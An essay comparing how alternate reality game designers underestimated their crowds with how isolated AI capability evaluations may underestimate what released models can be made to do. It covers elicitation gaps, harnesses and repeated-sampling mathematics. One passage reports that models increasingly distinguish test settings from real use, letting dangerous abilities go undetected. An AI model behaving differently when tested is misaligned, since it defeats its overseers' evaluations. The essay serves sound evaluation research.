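# Why alternate reality game designers underestimated their players, and what it suggests about testing AI models in isolation

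## Alternate reality games and AI capability evaluations

An alternate reality game delivers its story and puzzles through ordinary media, such as websites, email, telephones and public places, to players who cooperate. A capability evaluation is a test meant to find out what an AI model can do, often before the model's release. Game designers and evaluators face a similar forecasting problem. Designers have to guess how quickly a crowd they have never met will solve their puzzles, and evaluators have to guess what such a crowd will manage to do with a model. Designers of several well-known games underestimated their players, who finished in hours or days what was supposed to last for days, weeks or months.

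### How the games work

Players of an alternate reality game get no rulebook, and often no announcement that a game has begun. They notice something odd in a film poster or on a website, follow it up, and find more. The designers, whom players call puppetmasters, run the game live. They read the players' forums, write new material as the story goes on, and sometimes answer the phone in character.

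The best-known example is The Beast, which a small team at Microsoft made in 2001 to promote Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence*. It had no title, no rules and no official launch. A trailer credited a "sentient machine therapist" named Jeanine Salla, and notches in the words "Summer 2001" encoded a telephone number. People who searched for the name or rang the number discovered a murder story set in the film's future. Game Developer's *The Birth of ARGs*, an interview with the lead writer Sean Stewart, reports 36 websites, 15 phone numbers and nearly 100 puzzles. Players pooled what they found in online groups, above all the Cloudmakers, a group of about 7,000, and within three days they had finished material meant to last weeks.

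The designers knew that players would talk to each other, and they planned for a crowd. SF Encyclopedia's *Beast, The* lists cooperation among the premises of the design, and Stewart told his interviewer that the whole game assumed a "group intelligence" and was too hard for anyone to play alone. Aaron Reed's *2001*, a history of the game, quotes another designer, Elan Lee, recalling that players had to read Morse code, speak Kannada (a language of southern India) and own a particular Japanese mobile phone. But the designers wanted the public to stumble on the game unprepared, so they could hardly test its puzzles on the public first. They also had only about two months between their first planning meeting and the day the websites went live.

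### What a capability evaluation is

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. Each test item is called a task, and each attempt at it is called a trial. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators run several trials of the same task.

The capability evaluations relevant here test whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by automating a cyberattack. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes three common approaches. Developers may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that they already consider safe. If that is inconclusive, they can test for a "bottleneck", a skill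 such as practical laboratory technique that experts believe keeps novices from making a working weapon. Or they can simulate much of the dangerous scenario by having novices work through a safe stand-in for it, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

Developers run capability evaluations on their own models. Governments and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also run them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's testing of leading systems before and after deployment. In 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

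The results of capability evaluations can affect how a company develops and deploys a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. These frameworks commonly tie precautions to capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model at the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI decided, on preliminary evidence, that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026),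 the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and left a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder to use than evidence that it has one, because a model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

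### Elicitation and the harness

Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the point of doing this well is to avoid underestimating what models can do. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) observe that safety organisations typically do this work in-house, and argue that one team's evaluation may not be enough.

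Much of the work goes into the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, but a harness lets it run a program, read the result and try something else. Anthropic's guide therefore treats evaluating an AI "agent" as evaluating the model and the harness together.

An invented example shows the difference this can make. An evaluator gives a model a server log of 40,000 lines and asks how many different addresses connected on a certain night. The model has to answer straight from the text and gets the number wrong in all ten trials, so the evaluator records that the model cannot analyse logs. Later, a user puts the same model into a harness that lets it write and run short programs. The model writes five lines of code to extract and count the addresses, and it is right nine times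 out of ten, although the model itself has not changed. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation found and what people can get the same model to do with more or better elicitation.

Any serious evaluator today would give a model obvious tools, such as a way to run code, but new tools keep arriving. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. It adds that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a model comes out. It advises leaving some room for such advances or treating the results as valid for a limited time.

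The evaluator in the example ran an isolated test, in which one team evaluates one model with a fixed set of tools and a limited number of attempts. Isolation keeps conditions the same from model to model and makes the cost predictable, but it also narrows what a result can mean. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration. Comparing published scores is also difficult, because when two teams test different models, each in the team's best harness, a difference in the scores may come from the harnesses. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) therefore ran five models in each of three harnesses on the same tasks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that bottleneck tests usually take one model at a time, so they can miss what somebody might do with two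 models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

This makes it hard to say what a score measures. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* strictly defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how the model will score, on some measure of risk, in a particular deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use and misuse. The company therefore adds safety margins when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The two positions are compatible, since someone deciding on a release needs an upper bound but an isolated test supplies a lower one. The margin has to cover the difference, and choosing its size means forecasting how much more other people will get out of the model.

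Scores can also be too high. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough for a benchmark (a standard set of automatically graded tasks) is precise enough for developers to train towards, so a good score may partly reflect practice on similar problems. They can be too low if a capable agent fails because it runs into a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests. The researchers also had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store, which took one avoidable human intervention and cost about $1,000. A benchmark needs many runs to produce its average, and repeating this task hundreds of times would be too expensive, but the researchers argue that the best case is more informative than the average for early warning.

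### The comparison

In both cases a small team forecasts how long a set of tasks will stay unsolved by a much larger population that the team cannot test beforehand. The game designers stated their forecast as a production schedule, while evaluators tend to leave theirs unstated. A company that releases a model because it believes the model cannot do something dangerous is predicting that nobody will get the model to do it, at least until the next assessment. OpenAI comes fairly close to writing this prediction down. When it accepts a risk, it records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold.

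In alternate reality games, the natural measure is solve time, the time from a puzzle's release to the first correct solution by anyone. Solve time also suits some AI risks. If one person gets a model to produce a working attack on widely used software, others can copy it, so it hardly matters how slowly everyone else was progressing. The measure is much less suited to harms that depend on reliability.

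Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week in early 2026, whereas there were only several thousand Cloudmakers. The Cloudmakers were also separate minds, while the users of one model all rely on that model and may share its blind spots. Unlike a puzzle, an AI model can also affect its own test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which is a reason for dangerous abilities to go undetected that is unrelated to crowds.

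What makes the population stronger than the test, and do the same causes apply when people use AI models rather than solve puzzles? The answer to the second question depends on what "embedded in many users and tools" means for a released model, since the phrase can refer to more attempts, better harnesses or communication between solvers.

More attempts can produce a success even if nobody making them is cleverer than the evaluator. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand tries, ten trials will very probably miss it and a hundred thousand will almost certainly catch it, provided the tries really differ from one another. A better harness raises the chance of success on each try, as in the server log example, and a single user can build one. Communication lets one solver start where another stopped. In The Beast, for example, one person noticed that "Summer 2001" has ten characters,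 the same as the number of digits in a US phone number. Callers heard a recording, and someone else worked out from its wording which address to email.

To separate the gains from more attempts, better harnesses and communication, suppose that every user of a model worked alone and never heard from the others. More attempts would help as much as before, a good harness would help only its inventor, and communication would add nothing. In practice the three mix, because people share harnesses, and the recipe for one spreads freely once somebody has published it.

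Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), writing from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a roughly similar division in *Position*. They argue that developers cannot predict every use of their models "in the wild", and they sort the improvements that come from outside the underlying model. Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, either for repeated attempts or for longer reasoning within one attempt. Systems gain comes from tools, prompting strategies and harnesses. Asset gain comes from giving a model something its testers never had, such as classified data; the nearest equivalent in The Beast is perhaps the player who happened to speak Kannada. Diffusion effects come from wide deployment and from interaction between AI systems, which can produce a "collective capability" that nobody could predict by studying the model. These effects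 match communication only loosely, because the paper's examples are mostly of things going wrong, such as one popular model's flaw turning up everywhere or failures cascading through financial markets, and it lists diffusion among the effects that may become prominent in the future.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any harness or extra computing can achieve. Many of the striking demonstrations did use models at or near the frontier, and the researchers concede that most systems built on such models do not meaningfully advance capabilities. They reply that cheap improvements let more people do something dangerous, even if the best models still set the upper limit on capability. They also suggest that elaborate harnesses can help more as the model inside them improves. If so, a safety margin that evaluators worked out on last year's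 model may be too small for this year's.

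## What the designers expected and what happened

Showing that designers underestimated their players requires knowing how long they expected their material to last and how long it lasted. Designers seldom publish their expectations. The main exception is The Beast, whose project leaders, Elan Lee, Sean Stewart and Jordan Weisman, have all talked about what they expected. Their figures disagree, as do the secondhand figures from journalists and researchers.

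### The Beast

Lee gives the most detail. In a talk some years after the game, which Reed quotes in *2001*, he showed a slide of the puzzle schedule for "Beat 1", with a colour for each level of difficulty. The team expected some puzzles to take players a day and others a week. Players would probably never solve a third group on their own, so the designers expected to have to give them the answers eventually. The team built a three-month schedule around these estimates. Lee said the Cloudmakers solved all the puzzles on the first day. The team threw away its planning documents after a week.

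Stewart's account is milder and much earlier. He told Game Developer in 2001, around the time the game ended, that players had gone through weeks of material in three days and that the team had realised it would have to double the content for the rest of the game. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wisdom of the crowd triumphs in alternate reality games* (2008) gives a third version, in which ten people made puzzles they thought would last a week and the crowd got through them in hours. The writers then worked more than 100 hours a week for months to stay ahead.

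The game researcher Jane McGonigal, who later worked with Lee and Stewart, published a paper on the Cloudmakers in 2003. Anamary's summary of that paper for a university class, *'This Is Not a Game'*, says the players solved three months of puzzles in a single day. In December 2004, MIT Technology Review's *Chasing Bees, Without the Hive Mind* called the story an "oft-told tale" and said the puzzles should have lasted a month.

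| Account | Date | Expected to last | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart, in Game Developer | 2001 | Weeks | Three days |
| McGonigal's paper, according to Anamary | 2003 | Three months | One day |
| MIT Technology Review | 2004 | A month | One day |
| The Christian Science Monitor | 2008 | A week | Hours |
| Lee's talk, in *2001* | Some years after the game | Three months | One day |

Taken at face value, these accounts suggest that designers underestimated their players' speed by a factor of between about five (two weeks of material in three days) and about ninety (three months of material in one day).

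The accounts probably differ less than they seem to, because the speakers were not all talking about the same thing. Stewart spoke of material, which includes pages of story as well as puzzles. The week in the Monitor's version could be the middle colour on Lee's slide. The three months are harder to explain. "Beat 1" sounds like the opening of a longer plan, but three months is close to the length of the whole game, which ran from April to late July. If the schedule covered the whole game and the slide showed only the opening, the players finished the opening in a day, and the more dramatic claim comes from conflating the two. Lee's wording allows either reading. Stewart's remedy of doubling the content would make up for an error of a factor of two, nowhere near ninety, but the team may have stopped at double because it could not write any faster.

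It is also unclear which day counts as the first. The websites went live on March 8. Game Developer dates the first press coverage, by the film fan site Ain't It Cool News, to April 4, while Reed dates the tip that sent people searching to April 11. The Cloudmakers formed only after the game had come to public notice, so their "first day" came after the release and was presumably the first day of organised play. Counted from release, the earliest puzzles took about a month to solve, but for most of that month the game had no audience. That month can be left out when measuring how fast a crowd works once it is paying attention. But an estimate of when users of a released AI model will first manage something dangerous has to include the time before anyone tries.

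One piece of evidence casts doubt on the claim that players solved three months of puzzles on the first day. In *A Real Little Game*, a second paper from 2003, for which she interviewed Lee, McGonigal describes a player called Monkey Stan, who posted a list of 22 of the game's websites within two weeks of the launch. Players had found only 6 of them by spotting clues or solving puzzles. Monkey Stan had found the other 16 by looking up who owned the known sites and what else the same owner had registered. Lee's team had searched the pages for anything that might link them to one another, but had not foreseen that a player could get round the puzzles this way, or so quickly. The 16 sites may have belonged to later parts of the story, but players who had solved three months of puzzles on the first day might still be expected to have reached more than 6 sites, so the crowd may have been slower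 at the puzzles than the legend claims.

Most of the other players disliked the trick and agreed among themselves not to use it. One compared it to reading ahead in a novel. Their restraint protected what remained of the designers' schedule, but people who want to misuse a model have no reason to hold back.

### Expecting a crowd

The designers had planned for a group intelligence but still misjudged how fast it would work. Stewart told Game Developer that anyone writing a mystery for the web had to treat the potential players' resources as "effectively infinite".

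The designers could not have predicted from the premise how fast players would solve the puzzles. If the pool of talent is infinite, somebody in it can solve any fair puzzle, but the solution could take an hour or a month. To predict the speed, the designers needed to know how many people would turn up, how much time those people would give, and how quickly a puzzle would reach somebody with the right skill. They had no earlier game of the kind to learn from.

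Stewart thought that their biggest underestimate was of how interested people would be. Adrian Hon, who moderated the Cloudmakers' mailing list and later became a designer himself, gives an idea of the interest in *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon* (2020), an essay comparing the games with a conspiracy theory. By the end of the day on which Ain't It Cool News published the tip, he writes, the game's websites had received 25 million hits. (A hit is a request for a file, and one visitor can easily make dozens, so the number of people was far smaller.)

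Weisman blames a different estimate. In VideoGamer's *How Halo 2 and A.I. gave birth to Alternate Reality Games*, he recalls roughly calculating before the launch that 300,000 players would be within a couple of degrees of separation of every field of knowledge on the planet. A player stuck on an obscure script, for example, would know someone who knew someone who could read it. Weisman was right that the players could reach every kind of expert, but by his count millions of people came, and the experts were already among them. The players could therefore skip the search through friends of friends, which takes time because each step means waiting for a reply.

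Weisman also remembers how hard it was to get his own designers to make puzzles that one person could not solve, because all their training had taught them to do the opposite. The same habit may explain the labels on Lee's slide. A designer can picture a clever friend working on a puzzle and guess that it will take a week, but picturing 7,000 people working on it is much harder. This is a guess, since none of the designers has described how the team arrived at its estimates.

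A later episode in the same game is in some ways better evidence than the schedule, because by then the team knew how fast the players were and was trying to slow them down. It built a website that showed two eyes with a text box under each. Players who typed a character's name in one box and an emotional state in the other received a piece of media about that character in that state. The site had no instructions and, to slow players down, accepted only one attempt a day from each internet address. Weisman doesn't say how long the team expected the site to last. The players worked out what the boxes were for within hours. They then organised into groups, researched emotional states, assigned each player one character and one state to try, and collected everything on the site within 24 hours.

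"We were always wrong," Weisman told his interviewer. In this case, the designers had limited the attempts from each address but not the number of addresses, which hardly restricted thousands of organised players. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the site recognised 30 characters and 20 emotional states, which makes 600 combinations. One player making one attempt a day would need 600 days to try them all, while 600 players working from a shared list could do it in one day.

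### Ten balloons

A contest held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has a much better record of times. On December 5, 2009, DARPA moored ten red weather balloons at public places across the continental United States and promised $40,000 to the first person or team to report where all ten were. It had announced the contest, the DARPA Network Challenge, only about five weeks earlier. According to DARPA's report for the 2010 fiscal year (DARPA, 2011), the organisers had prepared for the contest to last several days. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) located all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

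According to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, an article that compares three of the teams, staff were due to take the balloons down at 5 p.m. local time, but DARPA was ready to put them up again for a second day and to go on accepting answers for up to a week. DARPA made these arrangements in case the search went slowly, so they don't show that it expected a slow search. The size of the error therefore depends on which time limit is compared with the result. A week is about 19 times as long as MIT took, but a finish at the end of the second day would have taken only three or four times as long.

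The result was also closer than it looks, because the balloons were displayed for limited hours. They went up at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and the MIT team finished at about 6:52 p.m. By then the East Coast balloons were due to be down, and the ones on the Pacific coast had a little over an hour left. A team still missing a balloon would soon have had to wait until the next day. The runner-up, from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, had nine balloons within nine hours but never received a report of the tenth, in Katy, Texas. Without MIT, the contest would very likely have gone into the second day the organisers had allowed for.

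DARPA's results for the other teams support this. The contest drew 4,367 registrants. Fifty-eight teams found two or more balloons, 19 found more than five, and one found all ten. The organisers' preparations would have suited nearly every team, but the best team alone determined how long the contest lasted. Likewise, an evaluator can accurately estimate what most users will manage and still misjudge what the most effective user will.

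The MIT team had heard about the contest only a few days beforehand. It set aside $4,000 of the possible prize for each balloon and promised to pay it out along the chain of invitations that led to the finder. The first person to report a balloon correctly would get $2,000. Whoever had invited the finder would get $1,000, whoever had invited that person $500, the next one up $250, and so on, with the remainder going to charity. The payments halve at each step, so a chain of *n* people receives

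2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + … = 4,000 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) dollars,

which always comes to less than 4,000. A chain of four leaves $250 for charity, and a chain of 15 leaves about 12 cents. The team could therefore let the chains grow to any length without promising more than the $40,000 it stood to win.

A flat $4,000 for the finder would have cost the team about the same, but it would have given people a reason to keep quiet, since every new recruit would be a competitor for the money. Under the halving scheme, a recruit could earn money for the person who invited them. Even people abroad, where there were no balloons, could profit from joining if they knew somebody in the United States. About a third of the tweets spreading word of the team came from outside the country, and some invitation chains ran to 15 people. More than 5,000 people joined the MIT team within a few days, while Georgia Tech, which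 promised the whole prize to charity, gathered about 1,400 in three weeks.

*Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (2011), the MIT team's paper in *Science*, credits the scheme with both spreading the news and giving individuals a reason to act. The comparison of the three teams is more cautious and describes the causes of the difference in recruitment as hard to determine. The contest ran only once, and the teams differed in many ways besides their payments.

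After recruiting people, the MIT team had to check what they sent in. It received more than 200 reports, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. Many of the rest were deliberate fakes, some with doctored photographs. The team had no time to build software to sort the reports and no trusted observers to send out, so its members read them and looked for inconsistencies.

The number of reports for a place helped somewhat, because a real balloon in a public park tended to draw several. But the hoaxers also sent several reports for each invented location, so the team looked at the wording. People who had seen a real balloon described the place in slightly different ways, such as by the street address, the crossroads or a nearby landmark, while the fake reports tended to give identical descriptions. The team also checked where each report came from, and became suspicious when somebody apparently in Los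 Angeles reported a balloon in Florida. Most of the doctored photographs lacked the DARPA employee and DARPA banner present at each real site, because the agency had not announced either detail in advance. Teams could also see on DARPA's website which of their submitted locations were correct.

Rival teams dealt with the same noise in other ways. Georgia Tech's organisers tried to speak to each person who reported a balloon, and when they could not, they rang nearby businesses and asked someone to look. A team from five universities got only one valid sighting from the observers it recruited. It found its other five balloons by searching Twitter, rival teams' websites and other public sources. One rival had accidentally published details of a sighting in Scottsdale, Arizona, and then tried to cover up the mistake by pointing to a different state. The university team worked out where the person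 who posted the details probably lived and matched the photograph to a nearby park.

The 8 hours and 52 minutes therefore include the time spent sorting good reports from bad ones while opponents tried to mislead. DARPA seems to have been more impressed than it had expected to be. Its report calls the problem "seemingly impossible", though it lists one of the contest's goals as proving that such a problem could be solved quickly.

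### When players were slower than planned

Players could also be slower than designers expected. Hon was the lead designer of Perplex City, a long-running game whose makers sold puzzle cards and buried a treasure worth $200,000 for players to find. In *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon*, he writes that players did not always solve puzzles as quickly as his team intended. They sometimes convinced themselves of a wrong answer. Some puzzles were broken and had no answer, so the team had to rewrite the story around them. Cryptic messages could lead players to pursue their own theories and ignore entire storylines.

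Hon had reason to notice slow players, because the story had to keep to a strict timetable tied to the release of the cards that paid for everything. If players took too long to find the treasure, the company might run out of money. The team behind The Beast worried instead about running out of things to publish, and it remembers players who were too quick. Both memories can be accurate, but each designer may have remembered best the error that threatened the project.

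Lee misjudged his players in this direction too, at least once. The players had found the name of Doug Zartman, a Microsoft executive, in the registration records of some of the game's sites. According to McGonigal's *A Real Little Game*, Lee's team opened an email account in Zartman's name, intending to hide clues in the inbox, then leaked hints to the password and waited for the players to break in. The frenzy Lee expected did not come, because the players had taken to ignoring whatever spoiled the illusion. Designers who forecast how fast people will solve a puzzle are assuming that people will recognize it as a puzzle and want to solve it.

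Other designers have described a production problem that can be mistaken for a forecasting error. Dan Hon, who worked on Perplex City, says that in every game he has been involved in, players got through the material faster than the designers could make it. In *Jim Munroe interviews Sean Stewart and Elan Lee* (Munroe, 2005), Lee said much the same about players who "burn through everything", and quoted Weisman's saying that the very few cannot entertain the very many for very long. A writer may need three weeks to build what players finish in an evening, and can fall behind even after predicting their pace correctly.

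After The Beast, designers planned for this. Weisman told VideoGamer that a team could produce only about 70 or 80 per cent of a game in advance and had to make the rest in response to the players. Designers could also set the pace themselves. *Why I Love Bees* (McGonigal, 2007) reports that the central mystery of I Love Bees (2004) took players nearly four months, but the designers had tied its clues to particular dates, so nobody could have got far ahead of schedule. Hon found it useful to be cryptic when he needed to control how soon players solved an important puzzle, such as the one that revealed the treasure's location.

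### How reliable the recollections are

The five accounts of The Beast all seem to go back to the same small team, so they are not independent. They do not become steadily more dramatic with time, as they would if each teller had exaggerated the last. The three-month figure was already in circulation in 2003, and the Monitor printed the more modest one five years later. Stewart's version deserves the most weight because he gave it within months of the events and had helped make the decision he was describing, which was to double the content. If he is right, the team was wrong by a factor of between five and ten, depending on how many weeks he had in mind.

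The designers also had something to gain from the story. By 2005 Lee and Stewart were selling games of this kind to advertisers. Lee told Munroe that a client could run a commercial on a cable channel at four in the morning, and the company would guarantee that fans stayed up to record it and analysed every frame. A story about players solving three months of puzzles in a day was very good publicity for such a company. DARPA had its own interest in the contest's reputation. The law that allowed it to award the prize required an annual report to Congress, and DARPA's report naturally presented the contest as a success. But the finishing time did not depend on anyone's memory. The report and the later article give different sizes for the balloons, ten feet across in one and eight in the other, but the same finishing time.

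Players' accounts give some support to the designers. One fan Reed quotes recalled that the group solved virtually any new puzzle before most members had a chance to see it. MIT Technology Review adds that designers who adjusted their puzzles during a game sometimes had to make them easier, but more often harder. This is the most useful of these statements for judging how common underestimating players was, because it covers mistakes in both directions, though it gives no numbers.

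Selection is a bigger problem than exaggeration. A designer who expects a puzzle to last a week and sees players solve it in six days has no reason to give a conference talk about it. The known cases were reported because the forecasts were badly wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often designers are wrong or by how much on average. An evaluator should not use the factor of five from The Beast as a safety margin, let alone ninety.

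A proper estimate would need a list of all the puzzles in a game, including the dull ones, with the expected and actual time for each. Someone could once have made such a list for The Beast. Lee's slide had the expected times for at least the opening part, and the Cloudmakers' archive, with tens of thousands of messages from the weeks of play, would have shown when the players solved each puzzle. Yahoo deleted the archive when it closed its groups service in January 2020. The Internet Archive still has copies of two guides by players that record the chain of discoveries.

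## Many attempts and rare skills

The Cloudmakers' archive is gone from Yahoo, so it is hard to measure how much of the players' speed came from having so many people. Simple probability shows how much could have, even if they had never spoken to one another.

### The first solver

Suppose that a puzzle takes a lone solver 21 days on average, and that the chance of solving it is the same every day, however long the solver has already been at it. If *N* such people work independently, one of them is *N* times as likely to hit on the answer in any given minute, so the first solution comes *N* times as soon on average:

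expected time to first solution = lone solver's expected time / *N*

With 1,000 solvers working independently, the expected time falls from 21 days to about 30 minutes. But many will try the same search terms and the same ciphers in the same order, and the second person to try a wrong cipher adds nothing. If their work is equivalent to only 50 independent attempts, the expected time is about 10 hours.

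Real solve times also have a minimum. The chance of success can't be constant from the start, because nobody can solve the puzzle before reading it. Someone has to find the puzzle, think of a method and carry out the steps, and adding solvers who work alone doesn't shorten any of that. If this unavoidable work takes two hours, the expected time is two hours plus 21/*N* days, which is about two and a half hours for 1,000 solvers and two hours and two seconds for a million.

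By the simple formula, 7,000 independent Cloudmakers would have finished a 21-day puzzle in just over four minutes, but the real Cloudmakers took hours or days. If they solved one of the puzzles in The Christian Science Monitor's account that were meant to last a week in seven hours, and a lone solver would have needed the full week, then the whole crowd did as well as 24 independent solvers would have. That number is only a rough illustration, because the designers were already trying to allow for a crowd, so the week was probably not an estimate for a lone solver. But a low figure fits the description in *2001* of a fairly small core of players who could follow the mystery closely enough to contribute.

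People also differ in speed. If ten out of 1,000 people would each take 21 days on average to succeed and the other 990 never would, the expected time to the first success is 2.1 days. If one of those 990 would instead take an hour on average, the expected time drops to slightly under an hour, even though the others are no faster.

### Rare skills

The one fast person is often somebody who already knows the right thing. Besides Morse code and Kannada, Lee's list of what players of The Beast needed included biology, binary numbers and the analysis of pixels in Photoshop. If a fraction *q* of people have a certain skill, the chance that at least one person in a group of *N* has it is

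1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

The table takes a skill that one person in 2,000 has, and then three such skills that are independent of one another.

| Group | Chance that someone has one given skill | Chance that the group has all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.05% | 1 in 8 billion |
| 10 people | 0.5% | about 1 in 8 million |
| 800 people | 33% | 4% |
| 7,000 people | 97% | 91% |

The group of ten is about the size of the team that made the game, and 7,000 is the number of Cloudmakers. The 800 comes from Stewart, who told Game Developer how much he enjoyed having 800 people read his text "down to the semi-colon". He was probably not counting carefully, but the difference matters, because a crowd of 7,000 usually has all three skills and a crowd of 800 usually doesn't. A designer who misjudges the number of players by a factor of nine will therefore badly misjudge how hard such a puzzle is.

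A puzzle near the end of The Beast required players to read lute tablature, an old notation that shows where to put the fingers instead of which notes to play. The players solved it, and The Christian Science Monitor gives it as an example of how no puzzle proved too arcane. A lutenist would recognize tablature at a glance, but somebody who had never seen it would first have to work out that the marks were music.

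The rate of one in 2,000 is invented, and nobody knows how many Cloudmakers could read tablature. Guitarists use a similar notation, so many players could probably have worked out some of it. A patient person could also have learned it from a book, so a lone player without the skill would have been slow but not necessarily stuck. The rate should also be the one among players, since people who hunt for clues in film trailers are more likely than the general public to know binary and may be less likely to play the lute. The assumption that the three skills are independent matters less, because if the same people tended to have all of them, the crowd's chance of having the full set would rise only from 91% towards 97%.

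Evaluators can recruit people with skills they know they need, as they do when they bring in biologists for biological risks. The table is more relevant to skills that nobody thought of. Current AI models already have some knowledge of Morse code, Kannada and tablature, so users are more likely to contribute an unusual speciality or an unusual way of asking than those skills.

### Repeated attempts by one model

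The formula for rare skills also gives the effect of repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model's coverage is the share of problems in a set that it solves at least once. It equals the chance of at least one success on each problem, averaged over the set. If the chance of success on a single run is *p* = 0.001, 100 runs have about a 10% chance of containing a success, and 10,000 runs have a more than 99.99% chance.

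An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to infer it from the results. If all 100 runs fail, *p* may be zero, but a model with a true success rate of 3% would also fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 3%. (The general rule is that *n* failures in a row leave room for a rate of up to about 3/*n*.)

At a success rate of 3%, a million attempts at the same task would produce 30,000 successes. The true rate may well be far lower, but even a rate of one in a million would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a model with that rate would pass the 100-run test 99.99% of the time. To rule out rates above one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million failures in a row. These figures count only attempts at the dangerous task, which most users never make.

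Cost keeps evaluators from running such tests. Kapoor and colleagues spent only $25 of their roughly $1,000 on developing the iPhone app, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check whether Apple had finished its review. Even at $25 each, 1,000 attempts would cost a single evaluator $25,000, while 1,000 users making one attempt each would pay only $25 apiece. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success on a hard task is weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go. They want evaluators who can afford it to report the success rate per dollar, or the coverage after many attempts, alongside the best result.

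Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the experiment at scale. They gave several models, all now long out of date, up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in published software, they stopped at 250 attempts because each one was a long exchange between the model and its tools. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults on one attempt and 56% within 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% on a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o, for under a third of the price.

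Coverage rose for nearly every model tested, but much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives if every problem has the model's average success rate.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | about 86% |
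| Pythia-160M, MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | over 99.9% |

The formula's estimate is too high because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that a model solves ten problems out of 100 with probability 0.1 each and has no chance at the other 90. Its average success rate is 1%. At that rate, the formula predicts that a thousand attempts per problem would solve practically all 100, but the model would solve only the first ten. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula, applied to an average success rate, always gives an upper bound when difficulty varies.

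Coverage can also grow slowly. If every problem had the same success rate, a fixed number of extra attempts would halve the remaining failures each time. When problems vary realistically in difficulty, the failure rate may instead fall in proportion to *n*^(−α), where *n* is the number of attempts and α depends on how many problems the model almost never solves. Halving the failures then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts in total, or four times as many if α = 0.5.

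Some problems may also be out of reach altogether. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models on the programming contests, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. These failures don't prove that the chance of success was zero, because successes that nobody has observed "may be rare rather than impossible", as *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) puts it.

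### Are the attempts independent?

Bay and Yearick measure whether correlation between one model's attempts makes them less useful than attempts by different people, and they find that it depends on what the attempts are for.

They borrow a formula from survey research, where people from one household tend to give similar answers. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, then *n* attempts are worth only

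*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In the data from Brown and colleagues, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at a problem were worth only about two. That sounds devastating, but it applies to estimating a model's average score on a benchmark. Someone who wants a better estimate should add problems, since the ten-thousandth attempt at an old one is almost useless. Someone who only needs one success can go on benefiting from attempts as long as the chance isn't zero.

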